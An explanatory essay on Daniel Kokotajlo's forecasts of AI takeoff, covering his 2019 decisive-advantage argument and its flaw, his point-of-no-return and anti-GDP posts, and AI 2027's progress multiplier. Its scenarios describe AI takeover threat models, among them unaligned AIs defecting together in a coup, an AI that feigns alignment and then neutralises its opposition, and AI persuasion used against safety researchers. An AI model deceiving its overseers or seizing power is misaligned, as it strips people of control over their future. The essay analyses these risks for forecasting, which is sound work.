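# Daniel Kokotajlo on points of no return and how to measure AI takeoff

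## The takeoff debate and Kokotajlo's 2019 argument about technological leads

Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI forecaster who left a philosophy PhD for research posts at AI Impacts, the Center on Long-Term Risk and then OpenAI, according to the AI Futures Project blog. He worked on scenario planning at OpenAI before he quit. He now directs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit whose first large project was the scenario AI 2027.

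Kokotajlo's work bears on the related topics of AI timelines and takeoff. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level, or economically important, to far beyond human ability, and its speed is how long that takes. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

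Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, pictured one project whose AI improves itself abruptly and leaves every rival behind. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many firms and countries advancing together. He also proposed the growth criterion, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

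Output here means gross world product (GWP), the sum of all countries' GDP. The International Monetary Fund projected growth of 3.0 percent for 2026 in the *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026*, and 3.1 percent in October, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that pace, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year (2^(1/4) − 1), and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. So a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense means growth at about six times today's rate, and it could easily count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

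Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, used the same measure for timelines. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as software with as much impact as the industrial or agricultural revolution. She measured that impact as a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth, from 2–3 percent a year to 20–30 percent. In her written definition, growth has to reach that rate only if people use the software everywhere it would be profitable.

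### Why the speed of takeoff seemed to decide who could win

Much of the interest in takeoff speed came from a worry about power. Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. An actor can have this advantage without ever using it.

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, explains how he connected this to the speed of takeoff. In the historical technology races he looked at, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. A six-month lead hardly matters if takeoff lasts decades, but if it lasts weeks, the leader can finish before the runner-up has begun. Even a runner-up that starts before the leader finishes may be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence, because progress is fastest near the end.

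Christiano replied in the same guide. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with an advance still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A billion dollars times 10,000 is ten trillion dollars, a modest fraction of world output.

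The two camps never settled the matter. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published chat, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's case line by line. Christiano's main premise was that before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will be a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. Yudkowsky answered that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the impact, citing chimpanzees and humans. He expected growth to stay near its trend until the world ended abruptly, without a four-year doubling first. Christiano still gave fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

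By 2019, Christiano's side of the takeoff debate had reassured many people that if progress is continuous and widely shared, no single project will ever get far enough ahead to take over. Kokotajlo accepted the premise but argued that the conclusion didn't follow.

### The 2019 argument

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed that Christiano was right to expect an industrial revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. ("Soft" here means what Christiano calls slow.) He then argued that there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would gain the ability to take over the world. He didn't expect a human group to actually take over. He worried that an unaligned AI inside the leading project might, and hoped that a project with an aligned AI could use its position for something better, such as helping the United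 Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects. He called this an argument by analogy, at best one argument among many.

Kokotajlo began by comparing military strength across history using the Elo ratings of chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above Poland, and about the same distance above the entire world of 1910. He claimed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, one state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. His evidence was mostly about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could keep shooting down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. He also pointed to colonialism, in which small advanced nations regularly beat large empires, and to the great powers of 1910, any of which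 could have taken most of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had stood aside.

Historians would probably attack this part of the argument first, and commenters on the forum LessWrong did so. One objected that Germany in 1939 depended on trade and supplies that the world of 1910 could not have provided, so its tanks would have run out of fuel. Kokotajlo thought Germany could seize western Europe before its economy failed, but allowed that he might be wrong. The same commenter raised Afghanistan, where the United States had an enormous technological lead and still suffered a political defeat. These objections show that beating an enemy's weapons and ruling its territory are separate achievements, and most of Kokotajlo's examples concern weapons, but they don't show that a 30-year lead is worthless.

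Another commenter pointed out that the figure of 30 years comes from large countries. An AI project spending a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy. It would have to double roughly seventeen times to match it, and nobody has shown that a 30-year technological lead makes up that difference. Kokotajlo agreed that the required lead must vary with size and said he should think more about how.

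Kokotajlo then argues that if a 30-year lead sufficed during the industrial era, and technology now moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 years to 0.3 years (under four months) should suffice.

The usual argument against any project getting that far ahead was that it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied with a toy model in which the leader can widen its lead without doing so. Each project produces innovations at some rate and chooses which to publish and which to hoard. A project can use everything public plus its own hoard. Suppose (the figures are only for illustration) that the public pool holds 1,000 innovations, the leader hoards 100, and each of ten rivals hoards 50. The rivals' hoards total 500, but each rival can use only 1,050 innovations, while the leader can use 1,100. This advantage lets the leader add to its hoard a little faster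 than any rival, so the gap widens, and it widens faster still if access to more innovations speeds up research.

The model only works if hoarding is possible, and Kokotajlo gave two reasons to think it would be. The first concerns leaks and spies. He expected successful spying to become only slightly more common even if research became 10 to 100 times faster, because people would still work in companies and governments, on much the same internet. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo said he was not very confident about this, and AI 2027, which he co-wrote, later made the theft of a leading company's model a turning point.

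His other reason concerned funding. A project that hoards its innovations gives up the income from selling them, but Kokotajlo thought a leading project could rely on funding from investors, a parent company or a government for about five years. He noted that AI companies already went years without profit, and that DeepMind was costing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year.

Christiano found this unconvincing. He argued that until a firm is a large fraction of the world economy, the revenue from selling its technology lets it grow faster than hoarding would. In the kind of boom both men were assuming, the effect is severe, because an investor rich enough to fund the leading project one year will be poor compared with the next year's investors. Kokotajlo granted much of this in the discussion, but suggested that a government could tax the whole booming economy and put the proceeds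 into one secretive project. Hoarding would then be possible, but it would require a state, and Christiano objected less to the argument when it was about states.

Kokotajlo also addressed why no country managed it during the Industrial Revolution. His answer was that England tried. It passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs carried the blueprints and expertise abroad. An entire economy leaks far more secrets than a single AI project does, and a country has to protect them for decades.

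Kokotajlo thought that if the other projects united against the leader, their coalition to share AI research would be harder to hold together than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. A coalition that succeeded would in effect be one more project, and could gain the decisive advantage itself. Christiano disagreed about what drives AI progress. He put more weight on computing power, energy and data, which anyone can buy in a market, and he expected a coalition to look much like the ordinary world economy.

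Kokotajlo ended with a sketch in which the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff and keep their discoveries to themselves. The best of them starts a year ahead, and leaks, spying and sales cut that to six months. By then, he wrote, six months is worth 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. His own factor of 10 to 100 gives 5 to 50 years, so the sketch requires a speed-up of 30 to 300 times by that stage. At the slow end of Christiano's range, a six-month lead is worth five years, well short of thirty. Kokotajlo's estimate of 30 percent or more was a judgement he didn't derive from the model.

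### The error he found

Kokotajlo promised a better version of the post but never wrote it, because while trying to answer his critics he found a mistake that, as far as he could tell, none of them had noticed. He described the mistake in January 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage).

He had mixed up two ways of measuring a lead. A lead can be measured in ideas, such as 300 that the leader has and the follower lacks, or in time, such as the three years the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. At a constant pace the two measures move together, but in a takeoff the same number of ideas takes less time to gain. A follower that gains 100 ideas a year needs three years to gain 300, while one that gains 1,000 a year needs 0.3 years.

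He compares this to two identical cars accelerating one after the other up a highway ramp. The distance between them grows, but if one entered three seconds ahead, it is still three seconds ahead at the top. The analogy fits the case in which every project hoards everything. In the model, progress is proportional to the number of ideas a project can use, so each project grows exponentially. When the follower has A·e^(kt) ideas, a leader τ years ahead has A·e^(k(t+τ)). The difference in ideas keeps growing while the delay τ stays constant.

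However, most of the ideas a real project uses are public, which makes things worse for the leader. Kokotajlo supposed that the leader discovers 10 percent of its new ideas itself and takes the rest from the public pool. As an invented example, suppose the leader starts 300 ideas ahead, which is three years at the old pace of 100 a year. Takeoff then raises the pace tenfold, so both projects receive 900 public ideas a year, while the leader adds 100 of its own and the follower adds 90. After three years the lead has grown slightly, to 330 ideas, but the follower now gains 990 ideas a year and can cover that distance in four months.

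This seriously weakens the 2019 argument. Kokotajlo had divided the lead a project *needs* by the speed-up, reducing it from 30 years to 3, but had not shortened the lead a project *has*. Faster progress shrinks both. He now wrote that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as growing a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the 20th century.

A commenter asked whether the ability to take over might depend on the lead in ideas. Kokotajlo said that it might, called his model "a bit janky", and said he would like to see data on whether the years needed for dominance have fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year. But counting in ideas would not restore the original argument. A requirement of 30 years at 100 ideas a year would be 3,000 ideas, and the leader in the example above has 330.

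### What survived

Kokotajlo still held that the lead needed for a decisive advantage shrinks as technology speeds up, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common. He withdrew his claim that such a lead would probably last through a takeoff, or even lengthen. A front-runner attracts talent and investment, can lobby for regulations that slow its competitors, and may get more data from having more users. He had earlier weighed these advantages against only spying and the cost of not selling. He now added that the lead itself shrinks automatically, and judged that the advantages would have to be very strong to overcome this.

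He saw one way around the problem, which was that takeoff might last years and still be uneven, with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research happening inside one corporation. He thought that would probably be enough. The invented numbers from before give reason for more caution. If the leader makes 300 of its 1,000 new ideas a year in-house and the follower makes 100 on top of the 700 public ones, the leader is 900 ideas ahead after three years, and the follower needs a little over a year to catch up. That is much longer than four months, but a tenfold speed-up requires three years. A longer takeoff or a weaker follower would change the result.

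The review also narrowed the dispute with Christiano. In the discussion of the original post, Christiano had agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He did not extend this to companies. He argued that a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, and that a project of that size would be a coalition of states.

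Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a corporation taking over the United States government through lobbying and activism enhanced by technology, and perhaps "some skullduggery", rather than through war. By then, AIs that the corporation had built or bought would already have taken over the corporation. He had made a similar point in the comments under Grace's guide, about the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Other readers objected that the Spaniards had local rebels on their side. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have such allies too, and that its takeover might look from outside like a war between human factions, one of which it was advising.

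If he is right about this, comparing a company's budget with the world's is the wrong way to judge whether it could take over. But the reply doesn't fix the toy model. It shifts the question from how far ahead a project is to how easily the project could capture much larger institutions, and the number of ideas it has hoarded is little help in answering that.

Kokotajlo recommended that LessWrong leave the 2019 post out of its annual review of the best writing on the site. A reviewer disagreed, arguing that the flaw at most adjusts the model's time margins and that the core claim stands, so a slow takeoff *can* still lead to a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo agreed that the claim stands, but he thought the corrected argument leads to nearly the opposite conclusion, because an automatic force now works against any one project to the extent that progress is spread among many. Both positions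 are defensible, because the post's title asserts only a possibility. The estimate of 30 percent or more lost its support, and Kokotajlo did not replace it. He predicted only that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, because society and its spies would not speed up as much as the technology.

By 2021, the catastrophe Kokotajlo found most plausible was a version of one of Christiano's own scenarios, in which powerful AI systems already at work throughout society decide together that it is time to defect, as in a coup. This would not require a leading project. He had also come to prefer a different definition of slow and fast takeoff, and wondered whether the old discussion was still relevant. He wrote that his thinking had shifted from decisive strategic advantage to points of no return, the times at which the people trying to reduce AI risk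 lose most of their influence over the outcome.

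## 2020: the point of no return and the case against GDP

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (October 2020), Kokotajlo defined the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. The idea came out of conversations about careers. People choosing a career often ask when AI will take over, because a plan that needs ten years to work is of little use if takeover happens in eight. Kokotajlo accepted the reasoning but thought they had the wrong date in mind. "AI takeover" usually suggests AIs in firm political control, ordering humans about and monopolising violence, but the last chance to prevent that might come years earlier.

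In one of his three examples, a developer has a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it isolated. Nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals its makers intend), rivals will soon have their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. Once a rival releases an unaligned AI, only another unaligned AI could oppose it. The AI might take years more to conquer the world, but nobody can prevent it.

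The next example involves only weak, narrow AIs, used throughout the economy. They are so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow development or keep them out of positions of power, and safety research falls further behind. In the last example, AI is good at little except persuasion. The factions with the most money and data have the best persuasion tools, and politics becomes so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously. So two of the three examples involve no AI that could take over by itself.

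Kokotajlo credited the philosopher Toby Ord with essentially the same idea. Ord had said that the date to focus on for existential risks is "the time when you can do something about it", and gave climate change as an example of effects arriving long after their causes. Kokotajlo later added that he meant points of no return caused by AI, and that someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should also consider nuclear war and pandemics.

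### The falling ball and the net

The main criticism came from Zack M. Davis a year later, when LessWrong reviewed its best posts of 2020. His critique received a $100 prize, according to the site's *2020 Review*. Davis agreed that the time to prevent something comes before it happens, but he objected that Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, treated the point of no return as a fact about the world, when it depends on what someone is able to do.

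Davis asked when it becomes too late to stop a falling one-kilogram ball from hitting the ground. The ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second, so a net that can absorb 49 units will catch it during the first five seconds, and a net twice as strong will catch it during the first ten. The question has no answer until somebody specifies the net, so it would be odd to treat the deadline as fixed and use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

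Kokotajlo agreed, and pointed out that he had defined the point relative to a "we", a group with some influence to lose. Davis wasn't satisfied. He expected real influence to be too complicated to yield a usable point, and he thought a pessimist should place most of the loss in the past, some of it when OpenAI launched and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment. The original post does mention that influence might be lost over years and that the loss might already have begun, but Davis thought this should have been the main idea and that Kokotajlo had treated it as an afterthought.

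Kokotajlo answered that he measured the loss from the influence people have now, which puts the point of no return in the future by definition. But if influence declines steadily, the date moves a year later with every year that passes. Suppose influence halves every five years, and the point of no return comes when 90 percent of today's influence has gone. Someone calculating in 2020 would put it about 17 years away, in 2037, while someone calculating in 2030 would put it in 2047. The date is definite only if influence drops steeply at some time, as it does when rivals are about to release an unaligned AI.

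The advice about careers still holds, because a person choosing a plan needs to know how much it can achieve by the time it takes effect, and a falling curve shows that as well as a date does. Kokotajlo offered to label the single date a "clarifying toy model" if the post advanced in the review.

### Growth and loss of control as separate effects

In December, Kokotajlo (2020) used the idea in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* to argue against economic growth as a measure. He objected to Christiano's growth criterion and to Cotra's definition of transformative AI. He also warned against using the economist David Roodman's model of world output to predict when AI will arrive. In that model, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, so output reaches infinity at a finite date, with a median of 2047. Kokotajlo calculated that this would put transformative AI in 2037,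 though he thought Roodman would probably advise against using the model this way.

Kokotajlo also disputed arguments he had heard in conversation. Some people said that a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2032 implied nearly a 50 percent chance of 8 percent world growth by 2025. Others said that transformative AI must be more than five years away because the economy showed no sign of it yet.

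Kokotajlo replied that faster growth would be an effect of AI progress. He couldn't think of anything else likely to cause it within twenty years, and he compared forecasting AI from growth to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures. Losing control would be another effect of AI progress. Each effect requires certain capabilities and follows them after some delay.

A little notation makes the structure clear. Let the capabilities that raise growth arrive at time T₁ and take D₁ years to have their effect, and let those that cause a point of no return arrive at T₂ and take D₂ years. The gap between the two events is then

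(T₁ − T₂) + (D₁ − D₂).

If both sets of capabilities arrive in 2030, but spreading through the economy takes five years and losing control takes one, the point of no return comes four years before growth rises. The two events coincide only if the arrival dates and the delays are both the same, or if their differences happen to cancel. Kokotajlo put the burden of proof on anyone who expects the events to coincide.

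That is a good reason to distrust growth as a proxy, but it doesn't establish which event comes first. Kokotajlo acknowledged that the point of no return might come years after growth accelerates. In the post he called the opposite order "reasonably likely", and when he reviewed *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* a year later he said it was probable. In the comments he explained that he would count an acceleration as noticeable only if growth reached something like 9 percent a year or more, about three times the usual rate. AI could therefore add two percentage points to world growth, which economists would notice, without counting against his prediction.

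### Why control might go first

Kokotajlo argued for the order he expected by listing nine scenarios, the last of which was "unknown unknowns". Most of them depend on the idea that seizing power, or stopping others from using theirs, could be easier than automating an economy.

Cost is the most persuasive reason. New AI abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems, but to replace workers throughout the economy, an AI has to be cheaper than they are. A government or a large company could pay a million dollars a day, or $365 million a year, for an AI that acts as the power behind a political faction. The argument is weaker for scientific work, where one discovery might repay that expense, but even then somebody has to turn the discovery into products before world output rises.

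That also takes time, because firms have to design and test products, build factories and chip plants, and compete with established companies that have already paid their fixed costs. Hernán Cortés, by contrast, conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo later added a suggestion from Yudkowsky that regulation might keep AI out of much of the economy until it is powerful enough to get around the rules.

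In 2020, Kokotajlo argued that an unaligned AI might not need to conquer anything. He described its opposition as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos", and thought it might be enough for the authorities to keep ignoring them. If the AI's safety training had failed, it could support the respected people who already said that the training had worked. Humans who dismiss the risk might also use AI tools to win the same argument, or persuasion tools might ruin public debate in general. These scenarios become less plausible as more people worry about the risk.

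He also included outright destruction. He asserted that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could speed up world growth, and that AI might make such a catastrophe easier to cause.

In another scenario, the technology exists but never reaches the market. In a cold war between superpowers, governments might keep most of the best AI research secret, so that growth stays ordinary while capabilities rise. Hoarding was also central to the 2019 argument, but there it had to widen the hoarder's lead over its rivals, and that step failed. This scenario doesn't need that step, because a state only has to avoid selling the technology.

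Finally, research might outrun deployment, which Kokotajlo called a "sonic boom". In this scenario, AI tools speed up research so much that by the time one invention has spread widely enough to raise growth, researchers have produced several better ones. At least one of these can quickly cause a point of no return. In the extreme case, a sudden takeoff, all the important skills arrive almost together and growth follows too late to serve as a warning.

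Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, later made a similar forecast in *My AI Opinions*. He gave a 50 percent chance that less than four years would pass between AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that is obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90 percent of fields. He expected this gap to be shorter than the time human-level AI would take to spread through the economy.

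### The precedent of European conquest

Kokotajlo cited colonialism as historical support. By 1700, he wrote, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans from forts and harbours along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Yet world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not pick up markedly until around 1850. In the year 1000 it was unclear which culture would dominate the world, but by 1700, he thought, people outside the West could do little to change the outcome. If AI compresses such a transition by a factor of 10 to 100, as Christiano expected, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 become somewhere between 18 months and 15 years.

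The date 1700 is early for the political half of this claim. In 1700, Mughal and Qing emperors still ruled most of India and China. Britain's conquest of Bengal began with the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and European states divided up most of Africa only after 1880. An outcome can become unavoidable long before it happens, but this is easier to say with hindsight.

The economic half faced a more damaging objection. A commenter used population as a rough guide to the size of past economies. The United Kingdom's population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39 percent between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76 percent between 1700 and 1820. World population growth also doubled between the first two periods, from 0.09 to 0.18 percent. Though low by today's standards, growth of 0.14 percent a year doubles a population in 500 years, which the commenter considered fast by earlier standards.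 Growth was therefore already rising while Europeans were conquering other continents.

Kokotajlo answered with estimates of world output, which grew by 0.27 percent a year in the century to 1600, 0.12 percent in the next fifty years and 0.40 percent in the fifty after that. An observer using those figures would have recognised a new era only in about 1700, after what Kokotajlo considered the point of no return. The commenter replied that the modern equivalent would be American output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7, with the upheaval coming during the second doubling, and he did not find that surprising. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent was weaker evidence than he had thought for a gap between growth and loss of control. He also agreed that GDP in the most advanced countries is a better measure than GWP, because growth should speed up there first.

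### A slow takeoff without GDP

Kokotajlo proposed to define a slow takeoff by the conditions that would make it safer or easier to manage. He asked how far five things would be true in the "crucial period", the time leading up to the first major AI-induced point of no return:

- Warning shots: smaller alignment failures happen before the catastrophic ones, and people can learn from them.
- Heterogeneity: the important AIs differ from one another, rather than all being adapted copies of one model.
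- Risk awareness: many more people are very worried about AI.
- Multipolarity: many projects share in AI progress.
- Craziness: the world is changing fast and in strange ways, and new technologies have upset people's strategic expectations.

The more of these hold, the slower the takeoff. One commenter suggested adding foreseeability, meaning that nobody builds an AI with some transformative ability while most influential actors think such an AI is very unlikely to be built within a year. Kokotajlo liked this and came to think his list was incomplete.

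The list captures much of what people hope for from a slow takeoff, but it doesn't really measure speed. A takeoff could last ten years inside one secretive project, or one year across fifty competing ones, and Kokotajlo gave no weights for comparing the two. He admitted that the definition was imprecise but said he preferred it to a precise definition of the wrong thing.

He invented two scenarios to show how far his definition and the growth criterion can diverge. In the first, AI products take years to spread, but weaker systems are already profitable enough to alarm everyone, warning shots are plentiful, and many different projects compete. An AI that only pretends to be aligned then neutralises its opposition before the products have spread. Research accelerates soon afterwards, and world economic growth jumps straight from 3 percent a year to 300 percent. Kokotajlo would call this takeoff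 slow, but it counts as fast under the growth criterion because output doubles in one year without first doubling over four.

In the other scenario, a government joins with a leading technology company and takes over the country's major computing centres. They build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. At that price a 2,000-hour working year costs $20 million, so the AI replaces few workers, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opposition quickly. High costs, shortages of computing power and leftover safety restrictions slow economic growth, and output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This counts as a slow takeoff under the growth criterion, although people lost control near the start.

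### The replies, and the missing metric

Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Kokotajlo reported that Christiano gave examples of AI technology with much shorter development cycles than past products, which would let companies deploy one version and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but didn't change his position. If Christiano is right, deployment delays are short and the "sonic boom" argument is much weaker, but the scenarios about secrecy and political manipulation are unaffected.

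Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, supported Kokotajlo by quoting the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer. These technologies raise output in the long run, but firms must first go through costly restructuring, and output, productivity and employment may initially fall. Past technologies therefore suggest a long delay before AI raises output, and Christiano's view holds only if AI is different. It might well be, since AI could do some of the restructuring itself.

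The disagreement also matters for timelines. In November 2021 Kokotajlo worked out what Christiano's view would imply if human-level AI arrived in 2030. World output would double over 2025 to 2028 and again in 2029, and it would probably already be accelerating as he wrote, but it didn't seem to be. By his account, Christiano and Cotra mostly took this as evidence against AI arriving within ten years, whereas he mostly took it as evidence against a slow takeoff.

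In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, a version of the same post, Kokotajlo answered further objections. One was that AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can cause a point of no return, so some acceleration in growth should come first. He replied that faster growth might require automating, say, 30 percent of human tasks, and that by then AI might well be able to do enough to cause at least one point of no return. This makes it possible for a point of no return to come before growth accelerates, but it doesn't make it likely, since nothing guarantees that the dangerous skills are among the first 30 percent.

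Another commenter defended economic power as an upper bound, arguing that an AI that controlled more than half of world output could probably take over by military force alone, without unproven powers of persuasion. The commenter suggested that forecasters could start from that level and adjust downwards for easier routes. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could forecast growth accurately enough for this, because growth depends on AI capabilities. The bound also gives little information about the cases that worried him most, in which an AI or a faction wins with a tiny share of the economy.

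He had no measurable replacement for GDP and wrote that he "didn't have a great one in mind". He suggested listing the skills that could lead to a point of no return and finding a metric for each. He thought the market value of leading AI projects was not a great proxy, but significantly better than gross world product because investors can price in future profits before output rises. AI 2027, published more than four years later, uses a progress multiplier that tracks the speed of AI research.

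## 2025: AI 2027 measures takeoff by the speed of AI research

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, a scenario, told mostly month by month, of how AI might overtake people. Lifland is a competitive forecaster, and Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In one ending the company's AIs take over the world, and in the other people keep control.

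Kokotajlo (2021) had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, in which he imagined 2022, then used that to imagine 2023, and so on to 2026. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander judged that Kokotajlo had got nearly all of it right, with some misses, such as a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. The new scenario continues to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues later stressed that 2027 was only their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

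AI 2027 mainly measures takeoff by the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI helping the research than it would with humans alone. With a multiplier of 5, a company makes five weeks' worth of ordinary progress in one week. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including time spent waiting for experiments. It excludes gains from using more computing power, which AI 2027 estimates account for about half of normal AI progress, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall AI progress only about fivefold.

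The multiplier also measures speed relative to human researchers. If they would run out of improvements after ten years, a company with a multiplier of 100 would run out after five weeks.

Faster AI research helps drive AI progress, which in turn raises GDP growth. In September 2025, Kokotajlo told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI companies plan to automate AI research first so that they can go faster. If they succeed, the multiplier should rise well before world output does.

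### The milestones and the time between them

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the scenario's takeoff numbers separately, in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assume that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and estimate how long it would then take to reach artificial superintelligence if the computing power used for training did not increase.

AI 2027 defines a superhuman coder as an AI that does the coding work of the AI company's best engineer 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers, using 5 percent of its computing power. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all AI research work, including deciding which experiments to run. On a logarithmic scale, a superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the company's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence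 has a similar lead over the best humans at every cognitive task.

For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how many years humans would need to cross it without AI help or additional hardware. They then divided that time by the multiplier, which rises along the way. The brackets give 80 percent ranges.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone | Calendar years to the next milestone |
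|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 0.3 (0 to 0.95) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 (0.04 to 56) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 (0.01 to over 100) |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

The four-year figure in the first row combines four possibilities. The first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman researcher (15 percent). It might need new training exercises that cost no more to run than the old ones (25 percent, about two years), or much more expensive ones (30 percent, about five years). Or it might need a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from less data (30 percent, also about five years).

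The later gaps are longer because of diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that improvements of equal size require multiplying the total research done so far by the same factor. Suppose it takes 10 years of research to build an AI as good as the median researcher and 5 more to match the best one, so the total grows by a factor of 1.5. The gap from the best researcher to the superintelligent one is twice as large, so the total must then grow by a factor of 1.5², from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19 years.

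### Why coding 100 times faster makes research only 5 times faster

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster. But the company's chips still have to run the experiments, and its researchers still have to work out what the results mean and what to try next. If coding took half of the time on a project, making it 100 times faster would only about double the project's pace, because the other half would take as long as before.

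They get more than a doubling because faster coding also changes how a company uses its chips. It can put all of them on its most important project, since they no longer sit idle while people write code (a speed-up of 1.5 to 3 times). It can also find ways to run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before they ruin a run (1.2 to 2) and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). But copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which slows research slightly (0.8 to 1). These factors multiply to about 5.8, and the authors settled on 5.

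They got 417 when they used the same method for the superhuman AI researcher. They thought this was too high and used surveys instead. From informal polls, they guessed that researchers with a tenth of their computing power would work 40 percent as fast. Researchers who work 30 times faster have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their own time. They estimated that this would cut the researchers' pace to 22 percent, leaving a net speedup of about 7 times. (The formula they cite gives 26 percent and nearly 8 times.) They multiplied the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, then roughly halved it for lack of diversity. The result was 26, and a differently worded survey led to 24.

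The agreement between the two estimates is less reassuring than it looks because both contain the same factor of 2.5, which comes from eight current or former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who were friends of the authors. The 5 for the superhuman coder also still rests on the method that gave 417 one step later. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge this problem and call the 5 "just a guess".

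The first step can be worked out by hand. Suppose the four human-only years of work are spread evenly and the multiplier rises exponentially from 5 to 25 as the work gets done. The time needed is

(4/5) × (1 − 5/25) / ln 5 ≈ 0.4 years,

or nearly five months. With a constant multiplier of 5 it would be 0.8 years. This is a simplification, because it uses one typical value where the forecast's simulation draws thousands from a distribution. The 15 percent chance of no gap at all pulls the median down to about 3.4 human-only years, and the same formula then gives 0.34, close to the published 0.3. For the two later steps it gives 0.30 and 0.16, matching the published medians.

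### How uncertain the forecast is

The median forecast is that superintelligence arrives in April 2028, about a year after the superhuman coder. The 80 percent range runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so the model gives at least a 10 percent chance that better software alone won't produce superintelligence this century. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the slow end was probably too slow. The range also omits uncertainty about the multipliers, which the simulation treats as known. If every multiplier were half as large, every step would take twice as long.

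Forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected a slower takeoff, with medians of 0.55 years for the first step and one year for the second. They thought humans alone would need 11.5 years for the second step, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, so they must have expected much less help from AI. Their medians imply an average multiplier of about 11 over that step, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's imply about 60.

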